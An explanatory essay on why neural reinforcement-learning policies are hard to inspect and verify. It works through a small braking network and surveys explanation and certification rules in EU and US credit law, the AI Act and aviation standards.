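# Opaque neural networks in reinforcement learning and the need for decisions that can be verified

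## Neural policies and the claim that they cannot be verified

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn it the most reward over time. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated road or a warehouse floor. At each step it receives a description of its situation (the state) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's designers write the reward function, which sets the reward for each outcome, but they don't show the agent the correct actions. It has to discover which actions lead to reward, including reward that arrives many steps later. Engineers have trained agents this way to play Atari games and Go and to control robots. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field,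 devotes a chapter to using reinforcement learning with large language models.

Training produces a policy, the mapping from each state to the action that the agent takes there. Murphy writes the agent's goal as the choice of a policy π that maximises

V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

where s₀ is the starting state, a_t is the action that the policy picks at step t, R is the reward function, and E stands for the average over whatever chance enters along the way.

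Many methods arrive at a policy through a Q-function, an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. Given good estimates the policy is simple: take the action with the highest one. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard recipe for learning them, Q-learning, which corrects an estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

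Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. Suppose the agent values a move at 4, makes it, earns 1 point and lands in a state whose best action it values at 10. With γ = 0.9, the updated target for the move is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises from 4 to 4 + 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 4.6.

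For a small game, a table can hold one such estimate for every pair of state and action. No table is big enough for camera images, so engineers use a neural network instead. A neural network is a function made of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple adjustment to the sum. In the common rectified linear unit, or ReLU, the adjustment turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Further units take these outputs as their inputs, until the last ones produce a Q-value for each action, or the action itself. Training repeatedly shifts all the weights slightly towards values that give better estimates or more reward. Combining reinforcement learning with neural networks in this way is called deep reinforcement learning, and a policy that a trained network computes is called a neural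 policy.

Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and reproduce every action, but cannot read the reasons for those actions from the weights. A system counts as opaque when a person cannot recover its reasons for acting by examining it, even with full access to its numbers.

### The claim of 2016

Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016), in *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, listed opacity as one of four shortcomings of deep reinforcement learning, along with its need for very large amounts of training data, its brittleness on new tasks and its lack of planning or causal reasoning. They wrote that it was typically difficult to extract "a humanly-comprehensible chain of reasons" for such a system's actions, which made these systems "unsuitable for domains in which verifiability is important". They proposed a hybrid in which a neural network turns raw input such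 as pixels into symbols for objects, their types and their positions, and a symbolic component learns from those symbols which action to take. They built a prototype for a simple game of collecting crosses and avoiding circles, and described the traceability of its decisions as "a step towards" greater transparency.

Two claims are involved, and either could be true without the other. The first is that opacity disqualifies neural policies wherever other people must be able to check what the system does. The second is that symbolic rules, if a system can learn them, provide the transparency that the network lacks. A symbolic rule here is an if-then statement over named objects, properties or measured quantities.

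Both are still in circulation ten years on. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural policies a major barrier to their deployment. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns the automatic control of mobile radio networks, presents if-then rules distilled from neural policies as transparent and verifiable. (To distil a network is to train a simpler model to imitate it. A typical condition in such a rule is that an indicator of channel quality has fallen below 5.)

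The 2016 paper does not define "verifiability", a word that appears only in the abstract. Its evidence for transparency concerns single decisions. Garnelo and colleagues point out that if the agent moves up towards a rewarding object, one can look up the Q-function for that pair of objects and find that it assigns a high value to moving up. This may or may not be what a safety engineer means by verifying a system. Such vagueness was common at the time. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers regularly called their models interpretable without saying in what sense, and asked that any such claim first fix a specific definition.

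### A braking policy small enough to rewrite

A made-up example helps to show what opacity amounts to, and what a rule would add. Take a car whose policy sees two numbers, the distance d to an obstacle ahead (0 to 100 m) and the car's speed v (0 to 30 m/s, the top speed being 108 km/h). A network with two ReLU units computes

h1 = max(0, 2v − d)

h2 = max(0, v − 20)

score = h1 − 2·h2 − 10

and the car brakes if the score is above 0. At 10 m/s with an obstacle 5 m ahead, h1 is 15, h2 is 0, the score is 5, and the car brakes. At 30 m/s with an obstacle 40 m ahead, h1 is 20 and h2 is 10, so the score is 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, and the car does not brake. It should. A car that slows by 8 m/s every second needs v²/16 metres to stop, which from 30 m/s is about 56 m.

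Few people would have spotted this from the three lines above, even though they are short. The −2 in the last line looks no more suspicious than the −10. But each of the two units is either off (its output is zero) or on (its output is a plain sum), which gives four cases, and in each case the score is ordinary algebra.

| h1 | h2 | Where this happens | Score | The car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
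| off | off | v up to 20, d at least 2v | −10 | never |
| on | off | v up to 20, d below 2v | 2v − d − 10 | when d is below 2v − 10 |
| on | on | v above 20, d below 2v | 30 − d | when d is below 30 |
| off | on | v above 20, d at least 2v | 30 − 2v | never |

In the third row the speed cancels: h1 contributes 2v, and −2·h2 takes 2v away again. In the last row the score is always under −10, because v is above 20. Put together, the four cases come to a rule of two clauses:

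- Up to 20 m/s, brake when d is below 2v − 10.
- Above 20 m/s, brake when d is below 30.

The rule agrees with the network on every possible input, and it makes the fault easy to see. Above 20 m/s, the distance at which the car starts braking stays at 30 m. That is enough at 20 m/s, where the car needs 25 m to stop, but too short from about 22 m/s upwards. A car that approaches at 30 m/s and starts braking 30 m from the obstacle still hits it at about 20 m/s.

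There is a second fault at low speed, which the high-speed collision would not have led anyone to look for. At 5 m/s or below, 2v − 10 is zero or less, and distance cannot be negative, so the car never brakes. If only the brake slows the car, it slows to about 5 m/s and then rolls into the obstacle.

The 2016 argument works in this small example because there are only two units. With 10 units there can be up to 1,024 combinations of on and off, and with 100 units about 10³⁰. Some combinations never occur for any input, but real neural policies have far too many units for anyone to write out the remaining cases, let alone read them. Computers can handle larger networks than people can, but only up to a point. Marzari and colleagues note that the computation needed for an exact check grows exponentially with the network's size in the worst case. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*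 (2026), exact methods handle only small to medium networks, while faster methods that only compute bounds on the output can leave a question undecided.

Besides being small, the example is easy because its inputs, distance and speed, are meaningful to a reader. A reader would learn almost nothing from a rule over the brightness of individual pixels, even if it matched the network exactly. Lipton argues more generally that a model's parts can be intelligible only if each of its inputs is. For the same reason, Garnelo and colleagues wanted a network to produce symbols for objects before any rule learning began.

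### Explanation, inspection and proof

Someone who asks to verify the braking policy could be asking for quite different things.

After a crash, an investigator wants an explanation of why the car took a particular action in a particular state. In the crash at 30 m/s, the nearness of the obstacle added 20 to the score, the term for high speed subtracted 20, and the remaining −10 kept the brake off. The car would have braked if the obstacle had been nearer than 30 m. This explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the decision.

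An engineer who reviews the policy before anyone drives the car wants to inspect all of it. The usual test is whether a person can take the inputs and the model and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton calls this simulatability, and the two-clause rule passes the test easily.

A certifier may want proof that a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Formal verification is a mathematical argument that the system meets the specification for every input in a stated range. Marzari and colleagues describe the basic task as showing that no input in a given set leads to a forbidden output, or else producing an input that does. For example, a specification might require a car travelling at 10 to 20 m/s to brake whenever an obstacle is nearer than its stopping distance. Suppose that at speed v the car brakes when the obstacle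 is nearer than 2v − 10 metres, and its stopping distance is v²/16 metres. It then starts braking at 10 m when it needs 6.25 m to stop at 10 m/s, and at 30 m when it needs 25 m at 20 m/s. Because v²/16 curves upwards and 2v − 10 is a straight line, the stopping distance also stays below the braking threshold at every speed in between, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many states in the range. If the range is extended to 30 m/s, the property fails. An obstacle 55 m away at 30 m/s is a counterexample, because the car needs 56.25 m to stop but brakes only below 50 m.

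Researchers mostly study these demands separately. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers on explainable reinforcement learning and sorts them by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of interactions or a whole policy. Other surveys cover proof. The separation makes some sense, since meeting one demand often leaves the others unmet.

A correct explanation of why the car braked at 10 m/s does not show what it will do at 30 m/s. An explanation can also be wrong. Lipton describes a system in which one model learns to act by reinforcement learning and another learns to describe its strategy in words, trained to match human players' explanations. The descriptions may sound right but misrepresent the agent's decisions, because the training rewards resemblance to what people said.

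A policy that people can read is not necessarily safe. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) studied decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on measured quantities. They used CartPole, a standard task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, and tried to prove that the pole would stay up and the cart within bounds for 200 steps from every permitted starting state. None of the trees that earned close to the maximum reward passed, and for one of them the proof reached only 27 steps. The method overestimates the set of states that the cart can reach, so a failed proof does not establish that the pole would fall. Readers also need to know what to look for in a policy. Someone who doesn't know how far a car travels while braking could study the two-clause rule carefully and find nothing wrong with it.

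A set of rules can also become too large to inspect. A person can follow one path through a deep decision tree, and so explain one decision, without being able to understand the whole tree. Lipton concludes that rule systems and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a long enough list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. This counts against the more hopeful of the two claims of 2016, because writing a policy in symbols does not by itself make it understandable. How much a reader can understand depends on the policy's length and on what the symbols stand for.

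A proof covers exactly what its specification covers. The braking policy provably brakes in time between 10 and 20 m/s, but a car that approaches at 20 m/s still rolls into the obstacle at 5 m/s. The proof is sound, but it applies to single decisions within a range of speeds, and the car leaves that range as it slows. Marzari and colleagues warn of a related problem in real systems, where a policy that is robust at every step can still become unsafe over a long run as small errors accumulate. Ruling this out requires reasoning about the policy and its environment together, which takes much more computation.

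A proof about a system also may not help anyone understand it. *VeriX* (2022) observes that verifying a property of a network does not explain why the network makes a specific prediction. Shields have the same limitation. A shield uses a model of the environment and a safety specification to work out which actions carry an acceptably low risk, and blocks the rest while the agent runs. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) find shields nearly as hard to understand as the neural policies they guard, since a shield is typically a huge table of permitted actions with no reasons attached. They add the reasons separately, and the shield blocks actions just as reliably without them. In their example, an agent at position 3 m has an obstacle at 7 m, and the user asks why it may not keep its speed. One small decision tree classes the state as critical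 because the distance is between 3 and 10 m, and another shows that only braking is safe below 5 m. A third shows that if the agent kept its speed, it would be at 5 m after one step and would collide within two more, even if it braked.

If verifiability means proof, opacity as Garnelo and colleagues described it does not prevent a network from being verified. A program that checks a property works directly on the weights and does not need a chain of reasons that people can follow. The obstacles are the size of the network, the length of the run and the difficulty of writing a specification that leaves out nothing important, such as what the car should do at 5 m/s.

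## What laws and safety regulators require of automated decisions

Legislators and safety regulators have had to decide who may ask for an account of an automated decision and what counts as giving one, which Garnelo and colleagues left vague. Their answers differ by field. A refused borrower may ask for reasons in plain language, while an aviation authority may ask for test records that account for every line of code. A neural policy could meet one of these demands without meeting the other.

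### Credit decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorises, or to which the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 applies whatever the technique, so it covers a simple rule that refuses everyone below a certain income as well as a neural network.

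Article 15(1)(h) also gives someone subject to such a decision the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

Lenders often buy a credit score from an outside agency, so it may be unclear who has made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The duties of Article 22 then fall on the agency as well as the lender, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the Court left the German court to decide whether the score had determined the lender's refusal and whether one of the exceptions applied.

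*SCHUFA* did not settle how much a credit agency has to reveal. That question reached the Court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, and the score it sent her showed very good credit standing. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false. Its expert thought the agency should give her the data it held on her, the formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that she could check these, the agency should also supply a list of scores from the six months before and after her assessment.

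The Court of Justice instead recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. Even if the system is complex, its operator must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step.

Under the words "actually applied", an explanation must by law be faithful to how the agency computed the score. An explanation that describes equal weights does not comply if the agency used some other method. But the person who asks has no right to inspect the model, and full disclosure could count as a failure to explain. Sending a decision tree with several hundred branches would probably be no more acceptable than sending the formula.

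The Court also suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. After the braking policy's crash at 30 m/s, an investigator could find the 30 m threshold by rerunning the network with other distances. Rerunning it with other speeds would show that no permitted speed makes the car brake when the obstacle is 40 m ahead, which would be a clue to the fault. The investigator needs only the network's outputs, so the method works equally well on a system that nobody can read. It becomes harder to use with more inputs, because many changes can reverse the same decision and someone has to choose which to report.

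If an agency believes that answering a customer would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer receives. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Article 58 of the GDPR also lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their work. The GDPR therefore lets officials inspect a model, but it does not require the model to be simple enough for them to follow by hand.

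### Refused credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, impose a narrower duty on American lenders. A lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant a statement of the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain one. The statement cannot just say that the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

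The official commentary on Regulation B says how lenders can find the principal reasons behind a score, and its method assumes a score that is a sum of points. One permitted approach compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 100:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 32 | −2 |
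| Time in current job | 10 | 28 | −18 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 22 | +3 |
| Payment history | 25 | 20 | +5 |
| Total | 90 | 102 | −12 |

If an applicant falls short mainly on time in the current job, the lender reports that. The commentary requires the lender to give the actual reasons, including any whose connection with creditworthiness would puzzle the applicant. The lender does not have to say why a factor matters, or even in which direction it counted.

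A neural network does not usually assign separate points to each factor. The effect of one input can depend on another, as in the braking policy, where speed raised the score through one unit and lowered it through the other. A lender that uses a network therefore needs another method to divide the result among the inputs, and different methods may give different answers.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons for a decision against an applicant. A footnote added that lenders who use after-the-fact approximations to explain a model must be able to validate them, which the Bureau thought might be impossible for less interpretable models. Circular 2023-03 later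 warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form when it was not the real one.

The Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other documents, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. It cited a general policy against issuing guidance. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), notes that the Bureau did not question the documents' content or conclusions in its withdrawal notice. Withdrawing guidance does not repeal Regulation B, which is a binding rule, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons. However, they no longer have the Bureau's official statement of how this requirement applies to complex models. Venable, a law firm, warns in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) that positions in withdrawn guidance may persist in state examinations, private lawsuits and court decisions.

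### The AI Act and the dates that moved

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness. Systems also count as high-risk if they are safety components of regulated products covered by Annex I.

Article 13 sets out what the supplier of a high-risk system must provide to the organisation that uses it, which the Act calls the deployer. The system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Its instructions must describe its accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. They must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, so the drafters evidently did not assume that every high-risk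 system would have this ability.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design the system so that people can oversee it. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. The article mentions the interpretation tools and methods available, so overseers could use a separate tool to interpret an opaque model's output. Neither article requires anyone to be able to step through the model's calculations, so a system could comply without being simulatable in Lipton's sense.

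Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on output from an Annex III system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* lists the exclusions, which include safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Many of the control tasks that suit reinforcement learning are in those sectors. The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. An essay published by AlgoSoc therefore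 predicts that it will remain secondary to its GDPR equivalent.

In July 2026 the EU changed these dates through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026). Three sections of Chapter III, including the classification rules and the duties in Articles 13 and 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. In *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum calls this postponement perhaps the most important change and says the Act's core obligations are otherwise unchanged.

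The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date, because the amendment on dates did not change Chapter IX, which contains it. It is unclear how much anyone can do with the right yet. It concerns high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but Article 6, which classifies those systems as high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that until then there are no high-risk systems to explain. A claimant could answer that the Annex III list already exists, and that legislators who postponed three named sections chose not to postpone this right. The amended provision on dates does not resolve the disagreement.

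Under the amended Article 111(2), the EU AI Act exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III takes effect. They lose this exemption if the system's design later changes significantly. A bank with an unchanged scoring model could rely on it well after 2027, though the bank would still have to answer requests under the GDPR. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

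The Omnibus removes machinery, including robots, from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk rules apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude systems intended solely to optimise performance. A neural policy that keeps a warehouse robot from hitting people would still be a safety component, but one that only shortens the robot's route probably would not.

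### Why learned weights do not fit aircraft certification

Aircraft makers have to show much more than lenders do, and before anyone flies. For software, they usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart issued as ED-12C. Authorities accept compliance as evidence that software is fit for an aircraft. The amount of evidence required depends on how serious a failure would be.

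At the stricter levels, developers refine the system's requirements until they are detailed enough to program. They then link each detailed requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. The links have to work in both directions so that developers can find missing code, as well as code without a requirement, which may do something nobody asked for.

If an engineer wrote the braking policy as ordinary code, one requirement might be that the car brakes whenever the obstacle is nearer than v²/16 metres. One line of code would calculate that distance and another would compare it with the obstacle's distance, d. At 20 m/s the formula gives 25 m, so the tests might place the obstacle at 24 m and 26 m. A reviewer could trace the number 16 in the code to the requirement, and from there to the car's measured braking power.

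No requirement corresponds to the −2 in the network's last line, or to any other single weight. Training produced the weights together because the combination earned reward. Developers can trace the code that does the arithmetic to requirements, but the behaviour that matters to the certifier depends on the weights. The code would be the same if the weights were different and the car drove into walls.

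The standard's checks on testing lose much of their value for the same reason. Developers measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, and for the most critical software they must show that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's outcome. Two tests are enough to switch both units of the braking network on and off. At 10 m/s with an obstacle 50 m away, both units are off and the car rightly does not brake. At 25 m/s with an obstacle 10 m away, both are on, the score is 40 − 10 − 10 = 20, and the car rightly brakes. Both tests pass, but the car still fails to brake at 30 m/s with an obstacle 40 m ahead. A competent tester would still find this fault by trying various speeds with the obstacle near the stopping distance. But when the input is camera images, nobody can write a requirement for every scene and test around its boundaries.

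The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing an approach called learning assurance, which would require evidence linking a system's requirements to its data and measured behaviour, but not an explanation of individual weights. EASA described the approach in a concept paper, whose second issue appeared in 2024, and published a proposal for formal specifications, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Applicants would have to define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that their data represent those conditions. They would also have to document how they trained the model and test its performance and stability on data kept out of training.

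EASA's approach also calls for explanations, which an applicant could not offer in place of evidence on performance. Pilots and other users should receive understandable and reliable information about how the system reached its result when they need it, and investigators should be able to reconstruct afterwards what happened. DO-333, a supplement to the certification standard DO-178C, lets developers use formal proofs for some of the checks they would otherwise make by testing or review, but does not generally require them to. Researchers have proved properties of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance.

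The AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly. The European Parliament and Council amended the aviation safety regulation to require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include transparency (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14), so future aviation rules on these components will have to address both in some form.

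### Whether the law bans opaque models

None of the rules above bans opaque models in sensitive fields, although people sometimes claim that the law does. The rules differ mainly in what they require and from whom.

| Demand | Regime | Who may ask | What must be given | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining one decision | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A person subject to a solely automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied, in plain language | In force |
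| Explaining one decision | Regulation B (US) | An applicant refused credit | The specific principal reasons | In force; circulars on algorithms withdrawn |
| Explaining one decision | AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom a decision using an Annex III system affects badly | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Applies since August 2026; practical effect before December 2027 disputable |
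| Inspecting the system | GDPR, Articles 15 and 58 | A data protection authority; a court, in a dispute | The information needed for its task, including trade secrets | In force |
| Inspecting the system, in part | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The deployer and its human overseers | Instructions, limitations, interpretable output, means to override or stop | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Proving or testing properties | DO-178C | The aviation authority | Requirements linked to code and tests; proof accepted for some checks | In use |
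| Proving or testing properties | EASA's learning assurance | The aviation authority | Evidence on data, training and performance, with explanations for users | Proposed in November 2025 |

An opaque model with an added explanation could meet the first three duties. Article 86 looks the easiest, since a firm can describe the system's role and the main elements of a decision without giving much detail about the model. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively, which would be a stricter requirement. Under the GDPR and Regulation B, the added explanation has to be true to the model. A lender that cannot show this has a legal problem even if its customers find the explanation convincing. For that lender the duty works much like a ban on the model,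 although another firm with a better method could meet the duty and use the same kind of model.

Articles 13 and 14 also allow opaque models, provided that the deployer can interpret the output and intervene. DO-178C is the hardest to satisfy. Explaining one manoeuvre does not link a weight to a requirement, so a learned component needs a different kind of evidence from what the standard was designed for. The 2016 claim that opaque systems are unsuitable where verifiability matters therefore describes conventional aircraft certification better than it describes credit law. Whether regulators should accept tested performance without an explanation is a separate dispute that has been sharpest in medicine.

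None of the rulings and circulars above concerned reinforcement learning. SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet were about credit scores, and the American circulars were about lenders' algorithms in general. The AI Act's main high-risk duties do not yet apply to any system. EASA wrote its concept paper and its 2025 proposal for models that learn from a collected dataset, and left reinforcement learning for later. The requirement that data represent the operating conditions is hard to apply to an agent that produces its own training data by acting, because those data depend on what the agent has already learned to do.

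The AI Act comes closest to naming reinforcement learning in a new annex, which the European Parliament and Council added for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. These bodies must use the annex's codes to specify which technologies they are competent to check. One code covers "AI systems that learn from their environment", which fits reinforcement learning, and another covers symbolic AI. The codes do not set a lower standard for symbolic systems.

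GDPR and Regulation B would apply to relevant decisions made by a reinforcement learning agent, because neither depends on the technique used. Suppose a lender trains an agent to set credit limits, with long-term profit as the reward. The agent refuses a customer an increase because its Q-function estimates a value of 7.1 for waiting and 6.8 for lending more now. Those two numbers would not be useful to the customer. The lender would have to say which facts about the customer produced them, and perhaps which later events the estimates reflect, such as a default or a better moment to lend. Neither the Court of Justice nor the Bureau has said how much the stated reasons must include about these expected events.

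## Theory: why a neural policy is hard to inspect

A customer may fail to understand her credit score because the agency keeps its formula secret, because she has no training in statistics, or because nobody could follow the formula. Jenna Burrell separated these three forms of opacity in 2016, and Philosophical Disquisitions' *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016) notes that people had often conflated them. Lawmakers can address secrecy by forcing a firm to disclose its model or by appointing auditors to examine it for the public. Schools and specialist journalists can reduce technical illiteracy. Neither approach helps with the third form, which Burrell traces to a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning" (quoted in *Data over dialogue*, 2025).

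The two-unit braking network would be opaque in the first sense if its manufacturer hid the weights, and in the second to a driver who has never learned algebra. It is too small to be opaque in the third. A policy with thousands of units could be opaque in all three, and its owner might say it is too complex to explain when it is partly being kept secret. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns against accepting such claims uncritically, because the organisation making them also chose the model, often when a more explainable one would have performed almost as well.

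Lipton describes three ways a model itself can be transparent. Simulatability concerns the model as a whole. Decomposability means that every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency means understanding the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a unique solution. A large neural policy generally has none of these properties.

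### Units that respond to several things

In the braking network, h2 measured how far the car's speed exceeded 20 m/s. A programmer gives every variable a meaning like this, but training does not necessarily give one to every unit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a single unit may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such units polysemantic.

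The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Each feature gets a pattern across several units instead of a unit of its own. Suppose two units in a driving policy respond to three features:

| What the camera shows | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 1 | 0 |
| A red light | 0 | 1 |
| A wet road | 1 | 1 |

Someone studying unit 1 alone would see it respond to pedestrians and wet roads, and might wonder what they have in common. Later units can still distinguish the features. For instance, max(0, unit 1 − unit 2) equals 1 only for the pedestrian, and max(0, unit 1 + unit 2 − 1) equals 1 only for the wet road. But if a pedestrian and a red light appear together and their patterns add up, both units equal 1, and the later units detect a wet road instead of the pedestrian and the red light. This confusion does little harm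 if the features rarely appear together. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition, and suggests that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner patterns.

A network with more features than units cannot give each feature its own unit (*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026). Experiments on small artificial networks have produced superposition, so it definitely occurs in at least some situations (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2026). A polysemantic unit, which responds to several features, is weaker evidence of superposition, because such units also arise in networks with capacity to spare (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). For example, if a network with two units represents a pedestrian as (1, 1) and a red light as (1, −1), both units respond to both features, even though each feature could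 have had its own unit.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the same layer can contain both units with one meaning and units with several. An inspector cannot tell which kind a unit is by looking at its weights.

Researchers have partly undone the mixing with sparse autoencoders. These are second networks that re-express the activity of the units as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that methods of this kind have recovered millions of distinct features. An inspector could look at features instead of units, but there are far too many to read, and someone has to work out what each one means and how the network uses it.

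### Too many linear pieces

The braking network had four cases, each with its own simple formula. Mathematicians call such cases linear regions, or pieces. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives an example in which their number quadruples with each layer. As the input goes from 0 to 1, the first layer's four units produce a zigzag that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 twice. A second, identical layer that takes this output as its input repeats the whole zigzag on each of the four slopes, which makes 16 pieces. With L layers there are 4^L pieces, so ten layers, or 40 units, produce 1,048,576.

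*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves more generally that the largest possible number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of layers and polynomially with the number of units in each. This number can grow even faster when there are many inputs, as with a camera image. A bound in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) implies that some network with three layers of 30 units and at least ten inputs has more than 10¹⁸ pieces.

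Most networks do not approach these maximums. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) finds that an exponential number of pieces requires very special weights, and that small random changes to those weights remove most of the pieces. Along a straight line through the input space, the average number of pieces in a network with random starting weights is roughly proportional to its number of units. That is far below the maximum, but a network with 10,000 units would still have too many pieces along that line for anyone to read, and a single line covers very little of the space.

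A policy with many linear pieces may still have a short description. The correct braking distance, for example, is v²/16. The graph of this formula is a curve, which a ReLU network can only approximate with many short straight segments. Someone who listed the segments might never notice the formula. Attempts to replace a network with compact rules depend on such a simple pattern existing.

### What reinforcement learning adds

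Everything so far also applies to a network that sorts photographs. Reinforcement learning makes inspection harder because of how the agent learns and because it acts repeatedly.

The reward is a single number that shows how well the agent did but not why. Suppose every obstacle in training stands behind a traffic cone. A policy that brakes for obstacles and one that brakes for cones earn the same reward, so training does not favour the first. A photograph's label does not give a reason either, but it gives the correct answer, whereas the penalty for a crash after 40 steps does not identify the step at which the car should have braked. Lipton argues in favour of reinforcement learning that an agent can learn the effects of its actions by trying them, and that these effects are often hard to establish from records alone. Even so, the agent would learn that cones are harmless only if it met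 some without obstacles behind them.

The value of an action can depend on events far in the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 delayed by two steps contributes 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 to the estimate, the same as an immediate reward of 8.1. The Q-function stores only the total, so a reader who sees 8.1 cannot tell which of these futures it represents. The total also depends on what the agent will do later. At 20 m/s with an obstacle 60 m ahead, keeping speed is a good choice only if the policy will brake in time. An explanation of the current action therefore has to include the agent's future actions.

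The policy also determines which states the agent reaches. If a car learns early in training to brake well before obstacles, it will rarely be 5 m from one at 30 m/s, so the reward will hardly influence what the policy does there. An inspector who finds strange behaviour in that state has to work out whether the car could ever reach it, which requires a model of the car and the road as well as the policy.

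Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, encountered this problem in practice when they trained simpler policies to imitate neural ones. On classic control tasks and simulated robots, the imitators did worse when they learned only from states the neural policy had visited than when they also learned what it would do in states they had reached themselves. Kohler and colleagues think this is probably because of the difference in training states. An imitator that makes a small mistake can end up in a state the neural policy never visited, with no example to follow.

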